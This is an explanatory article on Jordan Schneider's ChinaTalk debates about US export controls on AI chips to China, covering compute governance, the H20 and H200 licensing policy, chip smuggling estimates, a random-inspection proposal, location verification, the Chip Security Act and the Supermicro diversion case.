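# Jordan Schneider on AI chip smuggling, compute governance and export enforcement

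## Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk and the US controls on AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Export controls forbid sending listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) closes with the agency's mission, which is both to run an effective control system and to promote American leadership in technology. Much of the dispute over AI chips comes from the tension between those two goals.

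Jordan Schneider has argued about the US controls on AI chips since early 2023 on ChinaTalk, the newsletter and podcast on China and technology that he founded and edits. He started it while studying at Peking University, where he arrived in 2017. ChinaTalk is now also a small think tank. In the summer of 2026, he said it had "five or so researchers" in a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*.

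Lennart Heim and Chris Miller are the most important guests on this subject. Heim was a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI when he first appeared on ChinaTalk in February 2023. By the end of 2024 he had moved to RAND, the American policy research organisation, and he was still there in August 2025. Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry, co-hosted Heim's first appearance. Schneider, Heim and Miller agree on much, but not everything.

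### Why compute

Compute is the processing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. *AI Compute 101* (Welch and Schneider, 2023) contains the first half of the February conversation, which began with the common division of AI's ingredients into data, algorithms and compute. Heim called the debate over whether compute matters most unsettled, and cited research finding that better algorithms had contributed as much as extra compute to progress in image recognition. He was more certain that the compute behind leading systems had doubled every six months for a decade. Chips had improved at the pace of Moore's Law, doubling every two years, and developers made up the difference by spending more.

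Heim argued for singling out compute because it is hard to copy, in the part of the discussion published in *Compute and the Future of US-China Relations* (Welch and Schneider, 2023). A thief who copies a dataset or an algorithm leaves the original in place, so both parties can use it, but a chip that is busy with one user's job cannot do another's. An intruder could hijack a data centre, but Heim thought the owner would notice, because the chips would be running at full capacity and the owner's own work would stall. The leading AI chips also come from very few factories, above all those of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and Heim doubted that he could build one of Nvidia's A100s in his lifetime. Together, these properties are the basis of compute governance, which means steering who can build or use powerful AI by controlling or monitoring access to compute.

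Schneider pointed out that people steal physical things as well, "it's just a little bit harder", and chips do leak into China despite the rules. Heim raised another weakness, that a Chinese firm can rent chips abroad without importing any. Training a model may take tens of thousands of chips, but the result is a file that can be stolen. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, recorded around the end of 2024, Heim conceded that whoever steals that file doesn't need most of the hardware used to train the model. The thief still needs chips to run it for millions of people, though, so the case for controlling compute is stronger for the use of AI than for its development.

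Schneider set out his own case in December 2024, in a conversation with Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Welch and Schneider (2024), in *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, give it as a chain of four steps:

1. The United States is in strategic competition with China.
2. Semiconductors and AI applications will shape the century.
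3. Of AI's three ingredients, hardware is the one where liberal democracies have the best chance of a lasting advantage.
4. Only aggressive government intervention can keep that advantage.

The third step turns Heim's argument into strategy. The problems start with the fourth. Schneider called the October 2022 controls excellent and said the October 2023 revision, though late, had closed major loopholes. He gave the December 2024 rules a C+ at best. He also conceded that the controls were not slowing China's progress in making advanced chips, which he blamed on execution. He thought writing good controls was "relatively straightforward". The government would draft the rules and back them with billion-dollar fines, and companies would comply. Allen described a messier process, in which several US agencies, American industry and allied governments negotiate 200-odd pages of rules once a year,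 while Chinese buyers and their suppliers look for gaps all year round. If Allen is right, the aggressive intervention at the end of this chain of reasoning requires a more nimble government than the US has.

Heim argued that the controls take time to work, and that many observers were too early to call them a failure when DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, had produced a model nearly as good as OpenAI's by late 2024. DeepSeek had reportedly bought 20,000 A100s before the rules tightened, and those chips stay useful for years. The controls take effect as newer generations of chips arrive, by limiting both the quality and the quantity of chips. Without the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, a country makes chips that fall behind by a factor of four to six rather than by 10 per cent. A lab with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and serves perhaps one million users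 instead of ten million. It then collects less data and revenue, so it buys fewer chips in the next round.

But Miller noted that AI chips were reportedly cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, and that the big Chinese technology companies, except ByteDance, had not raised their spending on AI infrastructure the way Google and Microsoft had. That looks more like weak demand than a shortage. It doesn't refute Heim's argument, which was about later years, but it is hard to show that a policy has failed if its effects are always expected later. Heim did say that the current controls would become ineffective if compute stopped being the main determinant of what AI can do.

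### From the first limits to the H20

The October 2022 limits covered only chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, which exchanged data more slowly but calculated just as fast. Heim judged it just as effective as the chip it replaced and estimated that the mistake in the rules had set the controls back a year. The October 2023 revision stopped sales of the H800.

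Nvidia responded with the H20, which it introduced at the start of 2024. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, from August 2025, Heim explained that the new limits covered computing speed but not memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory. Nvidia therefore gave the H20 about a seventh of the H100's computing speed but more memory bandwidth, at four terabytes a second. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese alternative, had a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes a second.

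Such a chip is poor for training a large model but very good for running one, because a model reads through its memory repeatedly as it produces text. The rule was aimed at training and allowed the H20, which became more useful to Chinese labs after the rule came out. Newer models "think" at length before they answer and so produce far more text, and developers use some of that text to train the next model.

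In April 2025 the Trump administration banned the H20. It used "is-informed" letters, which tell a company directly that it may no longer sell a product and are faster than ordinary rulemaking. Heim called the ban a big success. By August Trump had reversed it in return for a 15 per cent payment to the US government. He described the H20 as obsolete and said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

Schneider laid out the case on both sides in that August episode. Sales strengthen China's AI industry, which competes with America's, and some of the chips may end up with the Chinese military or security services. But sales also take customers away from Huawei and keep Chinese developers on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Miller thought both camps wanted American leadership in AI but disagreed over whether Washington could best achieve it by depriving Chinese firms of compute or by getting them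 "addicted", in commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's word, to American technology.

Heim focused on the number of chips sold. Lutnick had put Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, while Nvidia was projected to sell China a million H20s, five times as many. "If I could ask for one thing, please reduce the quantity," Heim said. Schneider added that Chinese companies were ready to spend billions on these chips because they found them useful. He was sceptical of the theory that selling them makes a war over Taiwan less likely, and guessed that chips would be about the twelfth thing a Chinese leader would consider.

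### What may be sold to China in December 2026

On 8 December 2025 Trump went well beyond the H20 deal, announcing that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, both much stronger chips, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, as JD Supra recounts. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* formally replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips, provided that they were already on sale in the United States. The ceiling for case-by-case review is a "total processing performance" of 21,000, calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

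TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new policy covers only exports from the United States, after an independent laboratory there has tested the chips. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that applications to ship the same chips from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. The chips therefore go to the United States first, and the US government collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff. The Chinese buyer must also have procedures for complying with export rules, including screening its own customers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the policy in a bureau statement, saying that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is close to Lutnick's argument the summer before.

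That policy was still in place in early December 2026. BIS issued a large new rule on 19 November, mainly about renting chips abroad, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no changes to the January policy. On 4 December, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) likewise described the H200 as a chip that Washington allows into China case by case. A company may therefore sell China an H200, an MI325X or a weaker controlled chip if it meets the conditions and BIS grants a licence. The January policy does not extend to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation above the H200. Congress was preparing to use the annual defence bill to ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

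US approval has not led to much trade. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Sales then rose before stopping. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, says Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. Kress gave no reason, and the halt may not last, because Huang has since returned as chief executive, as Nash (2026) reported in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*.

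Part of the explanation is that the Chinese government restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Reuters reported that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. That number is hard to reconcile with the 2.4 billion dollars in sales, which would work out to 4,000 dollars per chip, a fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales of the Hong Kong chips in another period, or the reported number is too high. If it is roughly right, there were three times as many chips in Hong Kong as Lutnick said Huawei could make in a year.

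### Ten or twelve to one

Schneider measures the contest by the total compute available to each side. He told Sebastian Mallaby, who hosts the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, that ChinaTalk had "run the numbers" and that the rest of the world, including the United States, had 10 to 12 times as much as the Chinese ecosystem could draw on. That comparison includes the chips each side makes or can get others to make, and access to cloud computing. Later in the interview he said 10 to 13 times, this time comparing what TSMC, Samsung and Intel can produce with the output of Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC, and he expected the ratio to hold for five years. He did not show the calculation or say how smuggled chips enter it. The forecast is firmest for manufacturing capacity, because factories take years to build. Access to compute can change much faster, as those crates in Hong Kong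 suggest.

He prefers this ratio to the usual measure of how many months Chinese models trail American ones. By his estimate, that gap went from 18 months to nine, back up to 12 and then down to about six, while the chip shortage persists and limits what China can do with a good model. Serving a model to the public takes far more compute than training it, so Schneider argued that China can give its models away to the world but will have few chips to spare for running them abroad. The shortage would also limit hacking, he argued, because even with a model as good as America's best, China's Ministry of State Security would have a tenth, or perhaps a hundredth, as many chips to run it on.

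Mallaby doubted that a lead in compute makes anyone safe. He said an attacker needs to succeed only once, and no amount of American computing power protects shoppers in a mall from an engineered virus. Schneider admitted he had no good answer on biological weapons, and claimed only that over 10 to 20 years he would rather the United States had more compute than less. He was also wary of giving Beijing chips in exchange for cooperation on AI safety. He thought such a bargain makes little sense if China's leaders do not believe the danger is real, and that if they come to believe it, they may act without being given chips.

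## 2023: the smuggling debate and the proposal for random chip inspections

In the February 2023 conversation with Heim and Miller, Schneider asked whether China could "contraband your way into having enough compute". He set aside small jobs, such as modelling a nuclear weapon on 2,000 chips, and asked about a future in which a single training run costs $500 billion. He said that buyers took millions of Nvidia's H100s a year, and that diverting some of them to a server farm in Guizhou, in south-west China, "isn't the hardest thing in the world to do".

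In the exchange that Welch and Schneider published, Heim brought up a smuggler who had tried to carry chips into China under a fake baby bump, and noted that only so many chips fit under one. Schneider replied that the woman was dodging Chinese import taxes, which is very different from a state seeking strategic goods. He added that a lot of cocaine gets in and out of every country, and said, "I think you can figure this out, especially if you're a nation-state."

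Miller thought cocaine was the wrong comparison. Cocaine ends up with a million consumers, whereas AI chips end up in "maybe a hundred different data centers", which show up on satellite pictures and need much more than chips to run. Heim added that he could probably make cocaine, while advanced chips come from a handful of factories. Schneider answered that the route can go "from narrow to wide to narrow": a chipmaker sells to a hundred distributors, they sell on to 10,000 or 100,000 places, and the chips come together again only at the end. He also didn't think finding the data center solved the problem, though the Air Force could bomb it in a war. Miller still thought the small number of final customers made the supply networks easier to trace.

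Schneider was right that determined buyers would get chips through. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, quotes Nvidia's chief executive telling senators on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Miller's point holds for the very largest clusters, but a satellite picture doesn't show whose chips are in a building, and the 2,000 chips in Schneider's weapons example don't need a conspicuous building. The small number of factories Heim pointed to doesn't stop resale, but it does mean that somebody can number every chip before it goes on sale. The proposal that Schneider and Heim made five months later depends on that numbering.

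### Registering chips and checking a sample

By July 2023, Schneider wrote, anyone could buy banned Nvidia chips on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app. He, Heim and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a remedy in a *Foreign Policy* article that ChinaTalk republished. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) argued that the licensing system focuses too much on the first sale. Officials had told other researchers that the Chinese and Russian militaries can set up a shell company within days to buy controlled technology, while investigators may need years to discover the smuggling, if they ever do.

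The scheme has three steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each controlled chip a unique ID, and the seller registers the sale with BIS under that ID.
2. Sellers notify BIS of secondhand sales and of chips that are lost or destroyed.
3. BIS picks chips at random from the register and makes an end-use check on each, to confirm that the registered owner actually has it.

BIS already made such checks on lithography machines. It could never track millions of chips one by one, but the authors argued that it doesn't need to, because the uses that worried them most, such as training a large language model or running ballistic simulations, take thousands of chips running for weeks. A smuggler who wants a supercomputer must therefore divert thousands of chips, and each one adds to the risk of discovery. The intermediaries in Schneider's route also matter less, because the registered owner has to produce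 the chip.

They estimated that 5,000 inspections a year would give BIS more than 90 per cent confidence that nobody was smuggling on this scale, and would cost less than $5 million a year. Fewer than a dozen companies sold chips powerful enough to fall under the controls, and inspectors could use the logistics networks those companies already had for maintenance. The article also recommended a larger BIS budget and identity checks on big cloud customers.

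### How far 5,000 checks go

The article gives the 90 per cent estimate without showing the calculation. The arithmetic here is not the authors' own, but it uses the standard formula for random sampling. Suppose that smugglers have diverted *k* of the *N* chips on the register and that BIS checks *n* of them. A single check misses the diverted chips with probability 1 − *k*/*N*, and all the checks miss them with probability (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

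1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*

With 5,000 checks, the chance of finding at least one missing chip reaches 90 per cent when about 460 chips in every million are missing. That chance depends on the diverted share of all chips, so the same smuggled supercomputer gets harder to find as the industry grows. The larger register in the table uses Heim's rough figure of 10 million chips for 2025 production as an illustration.

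| Chips on the register | Diverted chips | Chance that 5,000 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 99% | 2,300 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 39% | 23,000 |
| 10 million | 5,000 | 92% | 4,600 |

So the claim was sound for a cluster of 1,000 chips as long as the register held no more than about 2.2 million. With 10 million chips on the register, it still holds for a cluster of 5,000, but a cluster of 1,000 would probably go undetected in any one year. Restoring the 90 per cent chance of detection would take about 23,000 checks. At the original budget's maximum of $1,000 per check, that would cost around $23 million a year, about one per cent of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia made from selling less advanced chips to China in one quarter of 2026.

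Smuggling on the scale that analysts now suspect would be much easier to detect. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate of 100,000 smuggled chips in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. If 100,000 chips out of 10 million had gone missing, 5,000 random checks would find about 50 missing. Because a shell company tends to buy in bulk, one missing chip would give BIS a reason to ask to see all the others the company bought.

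This assumes that the sampling is random, that the register is accurate and that nobody can fake possession. A sample drawn only from countries that welcome American inspectors isn't random. A chip that its owner falsely reports as destroyed drops off the register, and the original seller may never hear about a secondhand sale. An owner with a few weeks' warning could borrow a chip and relabel it, so the inspector would have to read the ID from the chip itself.

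### Checking by signal

Location verification can do much of an inspector's job over a network, without anyone traveling to the chip, and it can cover every chip rather than a sample. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains one popular method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a signal to the chip. The chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip.

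Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out mainland China. The test is much harder to pass near the border. A server in Hanoi would have to receive the reply in under a millisecond to rule out China. Several servers together can narrow the location to a rough area, which is usually enough to tell whether a chip is still in the country that bought it. GPS would be less useful because its signals often can't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

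Someone trying to cheat can delay the chip's reply but can't speed it up, and a delay only makes the chip look as if it might be farther away. AI Frontiers notes that a reply consistent with half the globe would look suspicious. A chip in Shenzhen can't pass this check as one in Malaysia unless somebody extracts its secret key and puts it in a machine in Malaysia. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, says that according to Nvidia's public documents the key is on the chip itself, where it is very hard to remove. A state with the right tools might still be able to extract it.

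Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, the software update might cost less than a million dollars, and a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each per year. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, about the same order of magnitude as the inspections proposed in 2023.

### The Chip Security Act

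Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan House group followed within a week. One of them, Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, had first wanted a stronger measure. Reuters reported that his plan would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced chips, so that officials can detect diversion. By the same deadline, it would have to write a rule requiring reports to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it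 should be or shows signs of tampering. The original bill allowed only 180 days for both. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years.

The bill allows alternatives to location signals. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text from that July, lists several options: periodic audits at the customer's site, periodic certifications by an American company that controls the chips, signals to a landmark server, or another mechanism that Commerce approves. The March version keeps this flexibility, and Rehman reads it as requiring only one of the options.

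Rehman also notes that the audits are "periodic" rather than random, which could give owners time to move incriminating equipment in or out before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the wording matters because the sampling arithmetic doesn't apply without random selection. The bill also allows Commerce to record where each exported chip is and who has it, but doesn't require this, and the 2023 scheme can't work without such a record. Commerce could fix both problems when it writes the rules, or it could settle for paper certifications, in which case the law would produce no signals or surprise visits.

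Schneider's name is on the inspection proposal, but that doesn't mean he supports this bill. In July 2023 he argued for "targeted end-user checks", with in-person inspections of the chips, to enforce "the spirit" of the October 2022 rules. He had doubts even then, and told ChinaTalk's readers that policies like these might help bring about a technological future "that would invalidate the whole effort".

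In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks' office, shows that by July senators were planning to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed was Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Faisal reported that he gave it on 3 December, the day of the hearing with Huang. Politico described this as the first sign of his support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress was due to release the final text, which may differ from the March version, within days.

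### Nvidia's position and the other objections

In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and Nvidia declined to endorse the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that when he asked Nvidia's representatives about the technology, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is the only source for this account, as Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when reporters asked about it.

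But Nvidia's own products now make it hard to argue infeasibility. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips, to run its Fleet Intelligence software. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses data from the servers, including communication delays, to assess whether chips are where they are authorised to be. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep sending people to check customers' sites. The software monitors more than 100,000 chips so far, which is enough to show that it works in ordinary data centres but only about one per cent of Heim's figure for a single year's production.

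*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), covers other technical objections. Critics it cites say that smugglers could fool the system with proxy servers or artificial delays. That is a serious problem for any method that relies on an internet address, but a much smaller one for measuring delay, since a detour through a proxy only makes the reply later. Chips that don't reply at all are harder to deal with. Some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons, and the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't reply may just be switched off. On-site audits could cover those cases, which is a good reason for the bill to offer more than one option. Inspectors could then use missing replies to decide where to go, though a missing reply wouldn't prove anything by itself.

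Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, doubts that knowing a chip's location is very useful. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, points out that a chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. He expects tracking to burden honest firms while smugglers evade it, and would rather vet customers and watch resellers more closely. He is right that location doesn't show who is using a chip over a network. This gap is a reason to regulate remote access as well, but it doesn't help a smuggler who needs to get the hardware into China.

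The commercial objection is about trust. CSIS compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan to put encryption with official access into consumer devices, which gave foreign competitors a chance to market their products as more private. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, though Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress replies that a delay check reveals nothing about what a customer is doing with a chip, or even exactly where it is. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, expects verification to increase exports, because BIS could approve sales to countries it would otherwise consider too risky. Both sides are guessing about how foreign buyers will react. Nvidia's new requirement should provide some evidence, since its overseas customers will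 have to either accept the software or buy elsewhere.

In 2025 Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised a more basic doubt, telling Transformer that location verification only makes sense if the US government "cares about restricting China's chip access". Miller saw the White House giving more weight to American chip firms' market share, but noted that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were still banned and far better than anything China could make. The US has since approved the H200 for China, so smugglers have less reason to smuggle that chip and more reason to smuggle Blackwells.

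## December 2024 to 2026: evidence of smuggling and the weakness of enforcement

Schneider gave the December 2024 rules no more than a C+ because they came late and made too many concessions to industry. He discussed them with Allen and Patel in a conversation that he and Welch published the day after the rules were released. The rules were the first to restrict high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip. Patel estimated that it made up roughly half the cost of making the chip. The restriction didn't take effect for a month, and Schneider expected planes full of memory chips to fly to China over the holidays. Patel saw a reason for the delay, since the manufacturers held stocks of an older type of memory that Nvidia and Google no longer wanted.

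Patel was harsher about the gaps in the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled US goods only under licence. CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips, was not on it. Patel said CXMT had broken the 2022 limit of 18 nanometres with a 17-nanometre process, then relabelled the process as 18.5 nanometres.

Schneider didn't expect companies to put American strategy ahead of profit. He wanted the US to make violations expensive, as the Treasury had in the 2000s and 2010s by enforcing financial sanctions with very large fines. He saw no "meaningful penalties" for breaking the export rules beyond small smuggling cases and unfinished investigations of firms such as Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment. He would also have threatened Japanese and Dutch firms with billions in fines and removal from stock exchanges. Allen thought the controls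 needed those countries' cooperation, because otherwise their companies would sell what American ones could not.

Schneider thought US investigators and intelligence agencies could do little to detect violations, because it took a teardown by TechInsights, a private company that takes electronic products apart, to reveal that TSMC had been making chips for Huawei. Allen thought they could do a lot but weren't trying. He said declassified CIA papers from the 1970s and 1980s describe impressive work in support of export controls, whereas commerce secretary Gina Raimondo was surprised by news of an advanced Huawei phone while she was in China.

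### Proof or suspicion

Allen compared two ways of dealing with a suspected spy. Law enforcement presumes the suspect innocent until a court decides otherwise, while counterintelligence revokes the suspect's security clearance at once, because by the time anyone has proof, the damage is done. Allen said BIS worked only like law enforcement. It left many Huawei factories off the Entity List on the assumption that they made older types of chip.

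Patel explained that waiting for proof before listing a factory fails because a factory buys its machines before it makes chips. TSMC, for example, was going to spend 2025 buying equipment for chips due in 2026. If BIS lists a factory only after its advanced chips appear, the factory will already have most of its equipment.

Acting on suspicion can also do harm, and Allen granted that BIS had some good reasons for its habits. When the suspicion is wrong, American suppliers lose legal sales and an innocent firm loses its supplies, which hurts it more than losing a clearance would. The approach also needs good intelligence, which Allen said BIS wasn't getting. But the case for acting early is stronger with factories, because BIS can take a firm off the list later but can't take back a machine. The choice is harder with a cloud company in Southeast Asia that orders a lot of chips, since many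 such buyers are honest and Washington wants their business. In that case, BIS could hold the next shipment until an inspector has seen the last one, which would delay an honest buyer by some weeks.

BIS would not need new powers for this. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the Entity List as covering parties "reasonably believed" to act against US security or to pose a significant risk of doing so. That standard is far lower than the one a criminal court applies. Heim explained on ChinaTalk that the letters that stopped H20 exports in April 2025 also rested on suspicion.

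### Steve Burke's investigation

In August 2025 Schneider interviewed Steve Burke, the editor-in-chief of Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel that reviews computer hardware. Burke had just released a three-hour documentary on how Nvidia's graphics processors, which are used for both gaming and AI, reach China despite the ban. He told ChinaTalk that he had planned to find one person for each step in the supply chain and let them explain their part on camera.

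Burke began with a user, Vinci Chow of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, who wouldn't name his suppliers but told him how to look for some. Burke typed the names of banned chips into the shopping site Alibaba and found them everywhere. Two middlemen agreed to talk. One, a sole trader called Vincent, had to ask Burke whether the RTX 5090, a powerful gaming card, was banned. The middlemen's suppliers included a man in the United States who bought cards from ordinary Americans on Craigslist and Facebook Marketplace and got them to China. Burke thought he was the only one of them clearly breaking the law.

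Burke also filmed a repair shop that had no part in the smuggling but made it more valuable. When a card fails, the cause is usually a part worth about three cents rather than the processor. By replacing that part, such shops keep banned processors in use for longer. This one also added memory to cards to make them more suitable for AI.

The interviews are good evidence that the trade is easy and barely hidden, but they don't show its size. Schneider said that a professor with three or four A100s was no great threat to national security. He also raised with Burke an argument he attributed to Huang and the White House adviser David Sacks, that the systems that matter are too big and heavy to smuggle.

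The only evidence for Burke's answer is his own account. He said he had visited a testing firm in Taiwan and seen Grace Blackwell systems, which Nvidia sells as whole racks, in a room where he wasn't allowed to film. He asked where they were going and was told that a company had hired the firm to test them and send them on to China. Burke didn't name the firm or say how many racks there were. One witness's memory of a remark isn't enough to estimate volume, but it describes a route that investigators could check.

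Schneider suspected "an enormous iceberg" beneath the small operators in the film. He had compared chips to cocaine in 2023 and now compared them to fentanyl, but he noted that chip smugglers have an advantage because China doesn't ban the chips, so police there don't pursue sellers the way American police pursue fentanyl dealers. He assumed that the US Justice Department was building a handful of cases and had no systematic way to track tens of billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

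Nvidia's position at the time was that smuggling was a "non-starter". Burke said Huang had pointed to the arrest of some smugglers, who had made tens of millions of dollars before their arrest, according to the Justice Department. "That's a pretty good starter, and these are the stupidest ones," Schneider replied. Nvidia has since changed its argument. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) quotes the company warning in May 2026 that "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure", because it doesn't service smuggled systems. By December Huang was telling senators that smuggling does happen.

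One group in Gerut's article fits Schneider's description well. One of its alleged members texted another "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA" in a message that ended up in court records. A company's compliance checks stopped their $170 million order for 750 servers. Schneider is surely right that arrests undercount the trade. But if every arrest counts as a sign of cleverer smugglers who got away, no number of arrests could be evidence that enforcement is working, so his claim needs an estimate that doesn't depend on arrests.

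### How many chips

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the most detailed estimate. It puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Tim Fist, who wrote the 2023 inspection proposal with Schneider and Heim, built the model behind the estimate with Erich Grunewald.

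The model simulates two smuggling routes many times. In the first, shell companies buy small lots of chips from resellers in third countries and ship them on. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, order large volumes directly from server builders or chipmakers, and divert part of each order. Fist and Grunewald based inputs such as the number of fronts and the size of orders on known cases where they could, and otherwise assigned them wide ranges. The result is an extrapolation, and CNAS warns against reading it as a count of confirmed cases.

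As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings with stock levels implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. Sellers can exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips, so CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Much of the other evidence comes from journalists' interviews with smugglers and resellers, who may also exaggerate. The agreement between the two figures is therefore weaker support than it looks.

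The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent. For running models, the median was 6 per cent. If Schneider's ratio of 10 or 12 to one left smuggled chips out of the Chinese total, and they made up 10 per cent of the true total, a ratio of 12 would fall to about 11. If they made up 40 per cent, it would fall to about seven.

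### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men over an alleged scheme much like the second route in the CNAS model. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and director of Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

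The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the allegations. A company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, supposedly for itself. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States, then shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and on to the buyer. The buyer's shipping contractor repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. False documents persuaded Supermicro's own staff that the buyer was the end user.

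The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have not said publicly how much of that reached China in total, but they allege that at least $510 million worth did between late April and mid-May 2025. In another deal, mentioned by CNAS, 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, $510 million buys about 10,000 chips. One alleged ring would have moved as many chips in a few weeks as the low end of the CNAS range for all of 2024. The years differ and the price is rough, but the low end now looks too low.

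When Supermicro's auditors came in August 2025, the men allegedly showed them thousands of dummy servers, because the real ones were already in China. They reused some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates this to December 2025 and reports that Sun also lied to the Commerce officer. Anyone running the chip inspections Schneider proposed would have to expect such tricks.

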